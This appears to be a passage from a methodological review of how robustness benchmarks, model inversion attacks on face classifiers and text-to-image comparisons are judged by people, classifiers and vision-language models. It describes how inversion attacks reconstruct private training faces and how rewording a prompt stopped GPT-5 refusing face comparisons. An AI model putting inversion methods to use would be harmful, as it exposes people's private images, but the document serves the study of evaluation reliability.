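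*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) generates tests for models that locate objects in a picture, and still uses people to check them. Crowd workers saw the altered image with the model's exact instructions, and either drew boxes around the objects or rejected the task because the image or the instructions were unclear. At least 20 workers judged each of three sets of 48 tests, which makes the verdict on each image much more reliable than one from two workers.

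### The same assumption in robustness benchmarks

A robustness benchmark measures how often a classifier keeps the correct label when an attacker changes an image slightly. The attacker may choose any image x* that satisfies

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original and ε limits the size of the change. The benchmark counts an error whenever the classifier's answer differs from the original label. This assumes that O(x*) = O(x), where O is the label people give.

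In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for images that break this assumption, where a change within the limit makes people see a different digit but leaves the classifier's answer the same. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits, found the one closest to the original, and used it to alter the original within the limit. One author also edited 50 digits by hand.

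The researchers then asked 40 people to classify 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. People all gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, which suggests they were paying attention. The table shows how often the changes succeeded. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Limit on the change | Made by the program | Made by hand |
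|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed, typically about 25 | 55% | – |
| Each pixel by at most 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Each pixel by at most 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One classifier was mathematically proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change within the 0.4 limit. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label even where people would now give another one, so scoring against the original label counts the classifier as correct when it ignores a change that people can see.

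Tramèr and colleagues show that a perfect measure of distance between images would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance always puts images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels. Given one labelled example of every class, a program could then classify any new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. A distance such as LPIPS can therefore be fully reliable for checking whether an image has kept its label only if it could also be used to classify images perfectly.

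The high success rates in this study come from images that the researchers designed to change their label, so they do not measure how often an ordinary benchmark attack changes a label by accident. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined this for a standard attack on CIFAR-10 that changes each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. The paper's best network correctly classified 7,371 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a vision-language model, then classified the other 2,629 and rated their confidence as high or low.

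On average, the three people were right about 64% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The people did much better on the unattacked versions of the same images, so the photographs' small size and poor quality cannot explain all their errors. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images that the network got wrong, or 28%, were invalid.

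Bartoldson and colleagues call an image "invalid" if it no longer shows the original class. For 39% of these images, most people chose the same wrong class as the network. Such an image is valid in this report's sense but no longer matches its original label, so the benchmark counts the network's answer as an error even though most people agree with it. Other invalid images showed no clear object. Removing all 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

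The researchers also estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole benchmark, close to the limit they predict for ever larger networks. This assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right, which nobody checked. The altered digits show that a network can still give an image its original label when people no longer would, so the true human score could be lower. The estimate also relies on three colleagues who knew the dataset and had to pick one of ten classes even when they saw no object. The attack builds new images for each network it targets, so a list of invalid images made for one network may not apply to another, and people would have to repeat the check.

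## Faces reconstructed by model inversion: a classifier, a vision-language model and people

Robustness benchmarks score a classifier against the original label without anyone looking at the altered image. Researchers who reconstruct faces from a face classifier do check their images, but most use a second classifier to do it. Ho and colleagues argue that this second classifier accepts many faces that don't resemble the target, and they propose replacing it with Gemini, a vision-language model. Gemini does seem to work better, but the direct evidence comes from 215 images, and Gemini makes many more mistakes on reconstructions than on ordinary photographs.

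### The attack and its usual score

In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face classifier, but not to its training photographs, tries to find out what a person in those photographs looks like. The attacker uses an image generator G, usually a GAN trained on public pictures of other people, and searches for the generator input w that minimises

−log P(y | G(w)) + λR(w),

where y is the target person, P is the probability that the classifier gives to y for the generated picture, R is a penalty on unlikely pictures and λ sets its weight. The generator has learned to draw faces, so most results look like somebody. The privacy question is whether they look like the target.

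Researchers cannot use the classifier under attack, T, to judge reconstructions made from it, so they train an evaluation classifier, E, with a different design on the same private photographs. The "attack accuracy" is the share of reconstructions that E identifies as the target person. *Re-Thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reported an attack accuracy of over 90% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and warned of a clear risk of leaks. Two of its authors later worked with Ho on the critique.

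The critique has two versions, which use different judges. In *Uncovering the Limitations of Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025), Ho, Koh and colleagues had crowd workers label the reconstructions and urged the field to make human evaluation its main method. In their 2026 version, *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, most of the labels come from Gemini. The workers can be compared with Gemini because the two versions cover largely the same attacks and E's scores are nearly identical in both.

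### False positives as Type I adversarial examples

Here x is again a real photograph of the target, x′ is the reconstruction and f is an ideal judge. In a false positive, T(x′) = T(x) = y but f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier identifies the reconstruction as the target but a person would not. This makes it a Type I adversarial example, like Borji's heavily altered photographs. In the more familiar Type II, a tiny change alters the classifier's answer but leaves the picture the same for people. Evolved fooling images resemble Type I, and Ho and colleagues point out that, like inverted faces, they come from a search that raises a fixed network's score.

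For the usual check to fail, E has to make the same mistake as T:

E(x′) = E(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The search never uses E, the evaluation classifier. The researchers' explanation is that features which mislead one network often mislead another, which is known as transfer. To test this, they gave E the reconstructions that crowd workers had rejected. As a control, they used the same number of ordinary photographs from FFHQ, a public collection of faces, and paired each with the name of a random person from the private dataset. The table shows how often E gave the name paired with the image. PPA and PLGMI are two published attacks.

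| Attack | Evaluation classifier | Rejected reconstructions | Photographs of other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | InceptionV3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| PPA | MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
| PLGMI | FaceNet112 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The published version repeats the comparison for 18 more combinations of attack and network, using Gemini to classify reconstructions as successes or failures. Across these combinations, E accepted between 41% and 94% of the reconstructions classified as failures, and at most 0.9% of the ordinary photographs.

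The control rules out the possibility that E assigns names indiscriminately, but it does not show that the rejected reconstructions contain features invisible to people. A reconstruction may have the target's hair, age and jaw and still look like a different man. A person asked whether the two are the same will say no, but E must pick one of the 530 people in FaceScrub, the private dataset in the PPA attack, and the target may well be the closest match. A random stranger's photograph has no such resemblance, so photographs of people who look like the target would have made a better control.

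The 89% also depends on the workers' answers being right. If they had answered without looking, InceptionV3 would have accepted about 91% of the reconstructions they rejected, the same share as it accepted overall, and the observed 89% is barely lower. InceptionV3 accepted 92.5% of the reconstructions that the workers accepted, so its decisions were almost unrelated to theirs (Cohen's kappa is 0.04). Either InceptionV3 cannot distinguish good reconstructions from bad ones, or the workers' labels are very noisy, or both.

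Better evidence for transfer comes from a comparison that needs no labels. When the attacked network was ResNet18, which analyses images in the same general way as InceptionV3, InceptionV3 accepted 91% of the reconstructions and MaxViT, which is partly a transformer, accepted 79%. When the attacked network was itself a MaxViT, InceptionV3 accepted 79% and MaxViT accepted 90%. If acceptance depended only on resemblance to the target, the same evaluation classifier should have accepted more reconstructions both times. An evaluation classifier's score therefore depends partly on how similar it is to the attacked network.

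Ho and colleagues tried to reduce false positives by replacing InceptionV3 with MaxViT, an adversarially trained version of InceptionV3, or three classifiers together. Judged by the workers' labels, the false-positive rate fell from 89% to 74%, 63% and 72% respectively. The adversarially trained version accepted 68.4% of all reconstructions, close to the workers' 67.5%, but it often disagreed with them about individual images. It accepted 63% of the images they rejected and, as those figures imply, only about 71% of the images they accepted.

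### Gemini as the judge

For the published version, the researchers put each reconstruction and several real photographs of the target into one picture, with the question of whether they show the same person. They sent the picture to Gemini 2.0 Flash and instructed it to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses and to answer only yes or no. A "yes" counts as a successful attack. Judging 71,880 reconstructions this way cost about $21.

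They applied this test to 27 set-ups, each combining an attack, a target classifier and datasets. In the earlier version, crowd workers had already judged reconstructions from 21 set-ups that attacked undefended face classifiers. Workers saw one reconstruction beside four real photographs for up to 60 seconds and answered the same yes-or-no question. Each survey had 400 participants and covered 4,240 reconstructions for FaceScrub or 1,500 for CelebA. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions that each judge accepted in eight of the 21 set-ups, and the average over all 21.

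| Attack and target classifier | Private photographs | Generator's training images | Evaluation classifier | Crowd workers | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4 | 67.5 | 28.2 |
| PPA, DenseNet121 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 72.4 | 73.5 | 27.4 |
| IFGMI, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9 | 76.9 | 34.1 |
| IFGMI, ResNet18 | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5 | 62.1 | 1.6 |
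| PLGMI, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1 | 72.4 | 80.7 |
| LOMMA, VGG16 | CelebA | FFHQ | 63.1 | 65.7 | 56.1 |
| KEDMI, FaceNet64 | CelebA | FFHQ | 54.6 | 53.7 | 36.0 |
| Average of 21 | | | 78.0 | 70.6 | 47.8 |

Both versions conclude that earlier work overstated the danger, but their estimates of how much differ. The success rate of the first PPA attack was about two thirds when workers judged it and little more than a quarter when Gemini did. The widest gap is for the generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of faces in works of art. Workers matched 62% of its pictures to the person in the photographs, while Gemini matched fewer than one in 60.

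The correction is also much smaller for some attacks than for others. LOMMA is the attack from the 2023 paper that claimed over 90%. When LOMMA used a generator trained on other people's CelebA photographs, Gemini still accepted 79% to 81% of its reconstructions, depending on the target classifier.

### What a false-positive rate of 99% means

Ho and colleagues put their highest figure, 99%, in large type on their project page. It is the share of reconstructions rejected by Gemini that E accepted, for the PLGMI attack with a generator trained on CelebA. Gemini's answers are the reference, so any good reconstruction that Gemini wrongly rejects counts as an error by E.

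Even if every Gemini answer were right, the 99% false-positive rate would not show how far the attack's reported success is exaggerated. E accepted 98.7% of all the reconstructions in this set-up, so it would have accepted about 99% of almost any selection from them. The share of accepted reconstructions that were failures by Gemini's judgement does show the exaggeration. That share was 27% here, because Gemini rejected only about a quarter of the reconstructions, and 71% in the first PPA set-up, where the false-positive rate was lower, at 90%.

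The published version also gives false-positive rates measured against human judgements. These rates are much lower, at 43.7% for the evaluation classifier and 15.1% for Gemini.

### The check against four raters

To see whether Gemini could be trusted, Ho and colleagues sampled 30 reconstructions from each of ten set-ups and had four people judge each one. They kept the 215 images, out of 300, on which at least three people agreed, and took the majority answer as the truth. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people had judged to match and 22.88% of those they had judged not to match.

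With 215 images, those percentages correspond to 59 of 62 and 35 of 153. Gemini's accuracy was therefore 82%, compared with 71% for a program that rejects everything, and its kappa was 0.63. Gemini agreed with people much more closely than the evaluation classifier agreed with the crowd workers. But people had rejected 35 (37%) of the 94 reconstructions that Gemini accepted.

The researchers kept the 215 of 300 images on which at least three of the four raters agreed. This rule was lenient, since four people tossing coins would reach that level of agreement 62.5% of the time, which would have kept about 188 images. The raters' labels were clearly not random, because Gemini could not have accepted 95% of one group and 23% of the other if they had been. But the 85 dropped images were the hard cases, and Gemini's error rate on all 300 would probably have been higher.

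The same sample casts doubt on the crowd workers' ratings. Of the 300 reconstructions, 62 had a clear majority for "same person" and another 85 split the raters evenly. Even if all 85 had counted as matches, the success rate would have been 49%. The crowd workers' rates across the 21 undefended set-ups averaged 71%, and the lowest was 53.7%. Any difference between the ten sampled set-ups and the average would not easily explain a gap this large. It seems more likely that many workers were lenient or careless. The researchers could have checked this by including real photographs of the target and of other people, for which the right answer is known.

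On natural photographs, Gemini accepted 4.4% of non-matching pairs from FaceScrub and 8.3% from CelebA, compared with 22.9% of non-matching reconstructions. It still accepted 94% to 95% of matching pairs. Testing Gemini on ordinary photographs would therefore have greatly underestimated how often it wrongly accepts reconstructions, the images it was meant to judge. The higher error rate on reconstructions could be due to features that transfer from the attacked classifier to Gemini. It could equally be because failed reconstructions resemble the target more than a random stranger does, as in the control experiment.

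The judge's error rate also varies between set-ups. Gemini accepted only 1.6% of all the reconstructions from the MetFaces generator, so it cannot have wrongly accepted 23% of the failures there. Correcting an attack rate for the judge's mistakes therefore requires the error rates for that particular set-up.

### Why 22.9% and 15.1% do not match

Both figures are supposed to be Gemini's false-positive rate, with human judgements as the reference. The paper does not state which images the 15.13% covers. They cannot be the 153 non-matching reconstructions, because 23 errors would give 15.03% and 24 would give 15.69%. If 15.13% and the evaluation classifier's 43.70% are shares of the same set of images, the smallest set that fits both has 119 images, with 18 errors by Gemini and 52 by the classifier.

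The 119 may be the reconstructions that all four raters rejected. The other 34 would then be those that one rater accepted, and Gemini would have accepted half of them (17). That is plausible, because these faces are more ambiguous, but it is a guess. The percentages could also be averages over set-ups, in which case these counts would be meaningless. The published information is not enough to reconcile the two figures.

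The classifier's false-positive rate of 43.7% is also puzzling. With Gemini's labels, the rate was higher in 20 of the 21 undefended set-ups and averaged about 76%. The ten sampled set-ups reportedly included eight target classifiers and three public datasets. Any ten of the 21 that fit this description would average at least 68% with Gemini's labels. If the 43.7% does come from this sample, the choice of set-ups is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

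The table brings together the false-positive rates and what each of them takes as the truth.

| Source of the correct answer | Images | Evaluation classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known identity | Photographs of other people | 0–0.9% | 4.4% (FaceScrub), 8.3% (CelebA) |
| Crowd workers | Reconstructions, 21 set-ups | 42–98% | – |
| Gemini | Reconstructions, 21 set-ups | 41–99% | – |
| Four raters, majority | 153 reconstructions | – | 22.9% |
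| People, images not specified | Reconstructions | 43.7% | 15.1% |

Only the last row compares the two judges on what seem to be the same human-labelled images. Gemini does much better there, and would still be well ahead if its true rate were 22.9%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Gemini is the better judge of failed reconstructions, though the size of its advantage is unknown.

### Ranking attacks and defences

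A judge that is poor on single faces might still rank attacks correctly, as other networks largely did with the stages of model metamers. In a rough test using the published percentages for the 14 set-ups that use CelebA, the rank correlation between E's acceptance rate and Gemini's is 0.83. The correlation between the crowd workers' rate and Gemini's is also 0.83. The workers' rates range only from 54% to 79%, while Gemini's range from 36% to 81%. Noisy answers from the workers would narrow their range in this way but could still preserve the order.

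The agreement does not hold across the two datasets. Over all 21 set-ups, the correlation between E and Gemini falls to 0.28, because E scored the FaceScrub attacks high and Gemini scored them low. The CelebA and FaceScrub attacks also use different evaluation classifiers, so their scores are hard to compare.

Within each set-up, E barely distinguished the reconstructions that Gemini accepted from those it rejected. E's acceptance rates for the two groups differed by 16 percentage points with the MetFaces generator and by less than nine in every other set-up. Gemini's errors could make a real difference look smaller, but if they were unrelated to E's, error rates like those in the 215-image check would shrink the gap by only about 40%.

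As a practical example, the table covers defences against model inversion. It gives the percentage of PPA reconstructions that each judge accepted when the target model was a ResNet101 trained on FaceScrub.

| Defence | Evaluation classifier | Crowd workers | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 74.3 | 28.7 |
| Train only the later layers on private photographs | 34.2 | 74.9 | 25.1 |
| Remove some skip connections | 43.5 | 57.5 | 19.5 |
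| Remove them in a second stage of training | 42.5 | 64.2 | 18.4 |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.6 | 62.9 | 10.5 |

Training only the later layers on private photographs cuts successful attacks by 60% according to E, by an eighth according to Gemini, and not at all according to the crowd workers. Gemini and the workers both rate the two defences that remove skip connections (shortcuts past some layers) as better, while E ranks them lower. The agreement between Gemini and the workers is more convincing because they differ greatly on the level of risk.

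Ho and colleagues explain that this defence leaves T's early layers unchanged after training on public images, while E trains all its layers on the private photographs. The two networks then rely on different features, and E accepts fewer of the reconstructions that T accepts. E's score can therefore fall sharply while the faces remain about as recognisable. With this defence, E rejected 57% of the reconstructions that Gemini accepted. The paper concentrates on false positives, but these false negatives may be more dangerous for someone choosing a defence, because they make an unprotected classifier look protected.

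The researchers also tried two set-ups outside the main group. In one, the attacker sees only the classifier's final label, not its probabilities. Gemini accepted 73% of these reconstructions and E accepted 81%, including 79% of those Gemini rejected (E's false-positive rate). The other set-up replaced faces with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. E accepted 76% of the images that Gemini accepted and 58% of those it rejected, a larger gap than in any of the 21 face set-ups. It may be easier for a second classifier to judge whether a picture shows the right kind of object than whether it shows the right person.

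### Refusals, rewording and later models

Besides Gemini, the researchers tried GPT-5, which mostly refused to compare faces. They then removed the identity-related wording from the prompt. The table shows GPT-5's responses before and after this change, in per cent.

| Pairs | Prompt | Yes | No | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | Original | 17.5 | 2.7 | 79.8 |
| Same person | Reworded | 95.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
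| Different people | Original | 0.1 | 23.0 | 76.9 |
| Different people | Reworded | 5.6 | 93.3 | 1.1 |

A program that counts every response except "yes" as a failed attack would have recorded a success rate of 17.5% for pairs that all show the same person. With the original prompt, GPT-5 would have made almost any attack look harmless. Refusals should be counted separately, and a judge that refuses often is usable only if the questions it answers are typical of those it refuses.

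Rewording the prompt removed refusals, but the share of answered pairs of different people to which GPT-5 wrongly said "yes" rose from 0.4% to 5.6%. GPT-5 may have answered only the easiest pairs at first, or the new wording may have made it more lenient. In either case, an error rate measured with one prompt does not apply to another. Gemini did not need the rewording. In a test with pictures of dogs, it refused nothing and accepted 90% of matching pairs and 1.3% of non-matching ones.

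Ho and colleagues checked whether Gemini's verdicts were stable. Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 gave success rates of 28.4% and 29.1%. With two to five reference photographs, the rate was about 29%, with a spread of 1.8 points. Repeating the evaluation three times usually changed the result by less than one point. These totals do not show whether the two models accepted the same faces, or whether they accepted the right ones. No error rates on human-labelled reconstructions comparable to the 22.9% have been published for Gemini 2.5 or GPT-5.

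There appears to be no published reply to the critique, and no independent group seems to have repeated the 300-image check with a later model. Some researchers still use human judges. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, a paper from the same 2026 conference, applies model inversion to vision-language models and reports an attack accuracy of 61.21% from human evaluation. Human judges are safer here because a vision-language judge may share features with the model under attack, just as an evaluation classifier shares features with a face classifier.

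## Vision-language judges on images that a model selected or altered

Gemini wrongly accepted far more reconstructed faces than ordinary photographs of strangers, possibly because the attack had optimised those faces against a network. Vision-language judges can make similar errors on unoptimised images that another model picked from a larger set. In two checks where Bhatnagar had people label such images, the judges passed about a third or more of those that people called wrong, enough to hide most or all of a difference that people could see.

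### One model picks and another judges

The study compares two ways of getting more correct pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The first, reinforcement learning (RL), trains the generator further by rewarding images that an automatic checker accepts. The second, best-of-16, leaves the generator unchanged and draws 16 images for each prompt. It then asks InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, whether each image shows what the prompt describes, yes or no, and keeps the image with the highest probability of "yes".

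The 398 test prompts ask for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, for example "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". An image is correct if it shows everything in the prompt, so the test extends recognisability from a single class to a whole prompt.

Bhatnagar used two automatic judges. The first, Qwen3-VL-8B, is another vision-language model and answers separate questions about each part of the prompt. The second, the detector judge, finds objects with OWLv2, a network that draws boxes around them, and applies fixed rules to the boxes. It names each object's colour with CLIP, the network trained on images with captions.

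In preliminary tests, each of the two judges correctly counted the objects in 47 of 50 images that tested counts of five. Counts of six and seven failed the screening, so no prompt specifies more than five objects. A person checked 50 test images that both judges had passed and found them all correct.

The main test, fixed in advance, counted an image as correct only if both judges, the detector and Qwen3-VL-8B, passed it. On this test, best-of-16 scored 9.3 percentage points lower than a single image from the RL model. It scored 9.6 points lower with the detector alone, but 2.0 points higher with Qwen3-VL-8B alone. Because the two judges disagreed, Bhatnagar asked people to decide.

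### What people saw

The first human check covered 796 images, two for each prompt. One was the image InternVL3.5-8B picked from 16, and the other was a random RL image. The second check repeated this with a new random draw and added the picks of InternVL3.5-38B, a larger version of the same model. It covered 1,063 different images. The two checks overlap because the smaller model picked the same image both times for 140 of the 398 prompts.

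Two researchers made nearly all the labels, and most images have only one label. The labellers saw each image with a list of statements, such as "the laptop is left of the pizza", and marked each statement as true or false. An image counted as correct only if every statement was true. The screen did not show which model had generated the image, and when one labeller tried to guess the model for 48 images, only 20 guesses were right.

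In the first check, people called 70.4% of the picks and 75.9% of the RL images correct, a gap of 5.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 10.3). The second check, planned before anyone drew its images, gave a gap of 6.5 points (interval 2.0 to 11.1).

The table shows the percentage of images that each judge passed, with the first check before the slash and the second after it. InternVL3.5-8B made the picks. Bhatnagar added Qwen3-VL-32B and Idefics3-8B after the main analysis.

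| Judge | Wrong picks passed | Wrong RL images passed | Correct picks passed | Correct RL images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7 / 40.9 | 18.8 / 6.7 | 95.0 / 93.3 | 95.0 / 94.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1 / 35.7 | 14.6 / 7.9 | 90.7 / 89.8 | 94.4 / 94.2 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2 / 35.7 | 17.7 / 10.1 | 86.4 / 85.9 | 92.1 / 90.0 |
| Detector (OWLv2 and CLIP) | 13.6 / 16.5 | 9.4 / 6.7 | 78.9 / 75.6 | 89.7 / 86.7 |

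All three vision-language judges passed wrong picks much more often than wrong RL images. The detector instead rejected more of the correct picks than of the correct RL images. These errors changed the measured gap between best-of-16 and RL, shown here in percentage points. A negative number means RL is ahead.

| Who judges | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| People | −5.5 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.5 | +3.5 |
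| Qwen3-VL-32B | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | −3.8 | −0.8 |
| Detector | −10.8 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and detector must both pass | −10.1 | −10.1 |

Averaged over both checks, RL's lead was 8.0 points smaller when judged by Qwen3-VL-8B than when judged by people, and 4.5 points larger when measured by the detector. The evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B differs from people is stronger, because in the first check only its difference was still significant after correction for multiple tests.

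### Whether the judges share a fault

Bhatnagar attributes this to selection. The picker chose each of these images over 15 others, so the wrong ones tend to contain errors that a vision-language model fails to detect. The effect is clearest for position. On the 79 prompts that specify a position, human judgements put RL ahead by 37 points in the first check and 39 in the second. Idefics3-8B's judgements put it ahead by 16.5 points both times, and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 6.3 and 10.1.

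InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are both built on language models from the Qwen3 family, so the judge's errors might have come from a weakness the two models share. But Idefics3-8B, which another group built on Llama 3.1, passed nearly as many wrong picks. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times the size of the original judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, did little better. Raising the score that Qwen3-VL-8B required from 0.5 to 0.82, the value that best matched earlier human labels, lowered the share of wrong picks it passed in the second check only from 40.9% to 40.0%.

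The fault is therefore not confined to one model family, but it is less clear whether similar models share more of it. Bhatnagar also tried two pickers from other families, Gemma-3-12B and CLIP-FlanT5-XXL, and Qwen3-VL-8B rated their picks 3.2 and 4.5 points lower than those of InternVL3.5-8B. The paper takes this as a sign that a judge most easily misses the mistakes of a picker similar to itself. But the rule requiring both judges lowered the same pickers' scores by about 2 and 5 points, so they may have picked worse images, though nobody labelled those picks.

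The comparison also leaves some doubt about the effect of selection, because the picks and the RL images came from different generators. Wrong images sampled at random from the untrained generator would be a better control, because they would differ from the wrong picks only in not having been selected.

The detector judge's errors favour the RL model, which had been trained with a similar checker, the GenEval reward. That reward also uses a detector to find objects and the same CLIP classifier to identify their colours. Most of the judge's bias came from prompts with colours, where it passed 81.8% of the correct RL images in the first check but only 60.7% of the correct picks. On the other prompts, the difference was about 5 points.

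To test whether the shared classifier was responsible, Bhatnagar replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a network trained elsewhere. The difference on colour prompts fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. (The 22.8 differs slightly from the figures above because this test used compressed copies of the images.) Changing the classifier removed only part of the bias. RL may have taught the generator to draw colours that any program checking objects one at a time can read easily, though the study did not test this.

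Both kinds of judge thus favoured the images that a similar program had helped to produce. A vision-language model had chosen the picks, and a detector with a colour check had supplied the reward for training the RL model. Even if a judge is a different model from the picker or the reward, it can be too similar to it for a fair comparison.

The same disagreement appeared with FLUX.1-dev, another image generator. Best-of-16 scored 0.3 points higher than the RL version with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, but 9.2 points lower with the detector. No person has labelled these images, so the size of the true gap is unknown.

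### High agreement and a changed conclusion

Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same verdict as people on 708 of the 796 images in the first check, or 89%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published rates, is 0.71. The difference that the check was meant to measure disappeared when the model judged the images, although many researchers would accept a judge with this level of agreement.

| Images | People call correct | Judge wrongly passes | Judge wrongly rejects | Judge calls correct |
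|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 picks | 280 | 41 | 14 | 307 |
| 398 RL images | 302 | 18 | 15 | 305 |

People put RL ahead of the picks by 22 images. The judge made 88 errors, four times that margin. On balance, its wrong passes and wrong rejections added three images to RL's total and 27 to the picks' total, so the judge put the picks ahead by two.

Even errors at equal rates would have changed the result somewhat. Suppose a judge passes a share s of the correct images and a share f of the wrong ones, whichever method produced them. If a share q of a method's images is correct, the judge reports

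sq + f(1 − q).

For two methods with true shares q₁ and q₂, the reported difference is therefore

(s − f)(q₁ − q₂).

A judge that passes 90% of correct images (s = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1) is right 90% of the time. If those rates are the same for both groups of images being compared, the judge shrinks the difference between the groups by a fifth. A small effect may then lose statistical significance, but equal rates across groups can reverse an effect only if the judge passes wrong images more often than correct ones. Over all 796 images, Qwen3-VL-8B had s = 0.95 and f = 0.28. If these rates had applied equally to picks and RL images, the 5.5-point gap would have shrunk to 3.7. The rest of the change came from differences in the rates between the two groups.

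Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a judge for a comparison. Idefics3-8B agreed with people on only 85% of the same images, less than Qwen3-VL-8B, but its gap of 3.8 points was closer to the human gap. It wrongly passed 38 picks and wrongly rejected another 38, so its total for the picks matched the human total. Researchers cannot rely on errors cancelling by chance, and in the second check its gap was 5.8 points too small.

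A judge's errors are more likely to cancel when the images being compared come from similar procedures. In the second check, people rated InternVL3.5-38B's picks correct 4.3 percentage points more often than InternVL3.5-8B's. The difference was 3.8 points under Qwen3-VL-8B and 4.6 under the detector, although both were badly wrong about the gap between picks and RL images. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a biased judge can still help compare two versions of the same method.

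Altering the network that generates an image can also change the image. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced how features inside the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] influence one another. They tested their explanations by strengthening, suppressing or reversing a feature during image generation. For example, they compared ways of correcting a colour prior, a generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour.

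For ten of these experiments, annotators compared an ordinary image with an altered one made from the same starting noise. They answered one question by choosing from a fixed list of labels, without knowing which alteration the researchers had made. Five experiments had three annotators each, whose pairwise kappas ranged from 0.71 to 0.80, and the other five had one each. A vision-language model then relabelled all ten experiments.

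This design is sensible because it lets researchers compare the model with each annotator as well as with the majority. But using a model's labels can still change an experiment's result, even if the model agrees with annotators as well as they agree with one another. Qwen3-VL-8B's kappa of 0.71 with Bhatnagar's labellers would be just within the range of these annotators, though kappas from different tasks are only roughly comparable. A better check is to calculate each effect from both the human labels and the model's, and to compare the model's error rates under the different alterations.

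The distinction matters most where a vision-language model is the only judge, as when Mazur and colleagues repeated some analyses on two other generators, FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Good agreement on FLUX.1[schnell] would support these results only if the judge's errors were about as evenly spread on the other generators' images. People could test this by labelling a sample of images from each generator and each alteration.

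### How the question is put to the judge

The answers offered to people strongly affected how often they "recognised" fooling images, and question format may matter for models too. Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, trained image generators to avoid restricted content, such as weapons and copyrighted characters, and used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to check the results. They observed that asking an isolated yes-or-no question about each category draws the judge's attention to that category and biases it towards "yes". They give no error rates for this and no human labels, so the size of the bias is unknown.

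Their replacement lists 11 categories and "Other" in a single prompt. The judge has to cite visible evidence for every category it selects, then review its selections before giving a final answer. An image counts as restricted content only if the final answer includes the category requested from the generator.

Besides changing the format, the new prompt instructs the judge to be strict and sceptical and, in the review, to consider whether the picture looks like a good image of the category. The judge must drop a category if the subject looks malformed or poorly generated. It could therefore reject the category "handgun" for a distorted handgun that everyone recognises. In a safety test, such a false negative makes the generator look safer than it is.

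Rajan and colleagues tested each generator on 5,500 prompts, 500 per category. The judge found the requested category in 56.4% of images from a generator trained on all the data, 13.3% from their new design and 5.9% from a generator trained without the restricted images. Even if every detection in that last group was wrong, the judge made false positives on at most 5.9% of that generator's images. The figures give no similar limit for false negatives, whose rate could differ between generators if one draws more distorted objects than another.

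The question format may explain part of the leniency that Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Idefics3-8B shared. All three received the same questions about Bhatnagar's images, most of them yes-or-no questions about something the prompt had asked for, which may encourage a "yes". The format cannot easily explain all of the leniency, because the same questions led to far fewer wrong passes on RL images. Asking the same models an open question, such as "where is the laptop?", would help to separate the effect of the format from that of the models.

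### What agreement among models can establish

A panel of several models seems safer than one judge. If two judges give opposite verdicts on an image, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement reveals an error without a human label. The conflict between Qwen3-VL-8B and the detector led Bhatnagar to organise the first human check.

Agreement between judges is much weaker evidence. In the second check, Idefics3-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B both scored best-of-16 as 0.8 points behind RL, while human labels gave a gap of 6.5 points. The two models have different makers and sizes, so without the human labels their matching results would have looked like confirmation.

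How well a panel of judges would work depends on whether they make errors on the same images, as well as on their error rates. In the first check, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Idefics3-8B passed 41, 39 and 38 of the 118 wrong picks. If their errors were independent, all three would have passed only about four of these images. If their errors overlapped fully, all three could have passed as many as 38. Requiring all three to agree would therefore reject nearly all the wrong picks in the first case, but would be little better than using one judge in the second. Finding out which case applies requires comparing the judges' verdicts on individual images with human labels. A majority vote would help little even if errors were independent, since at least two of the three would still have passed about 31 of the 118.

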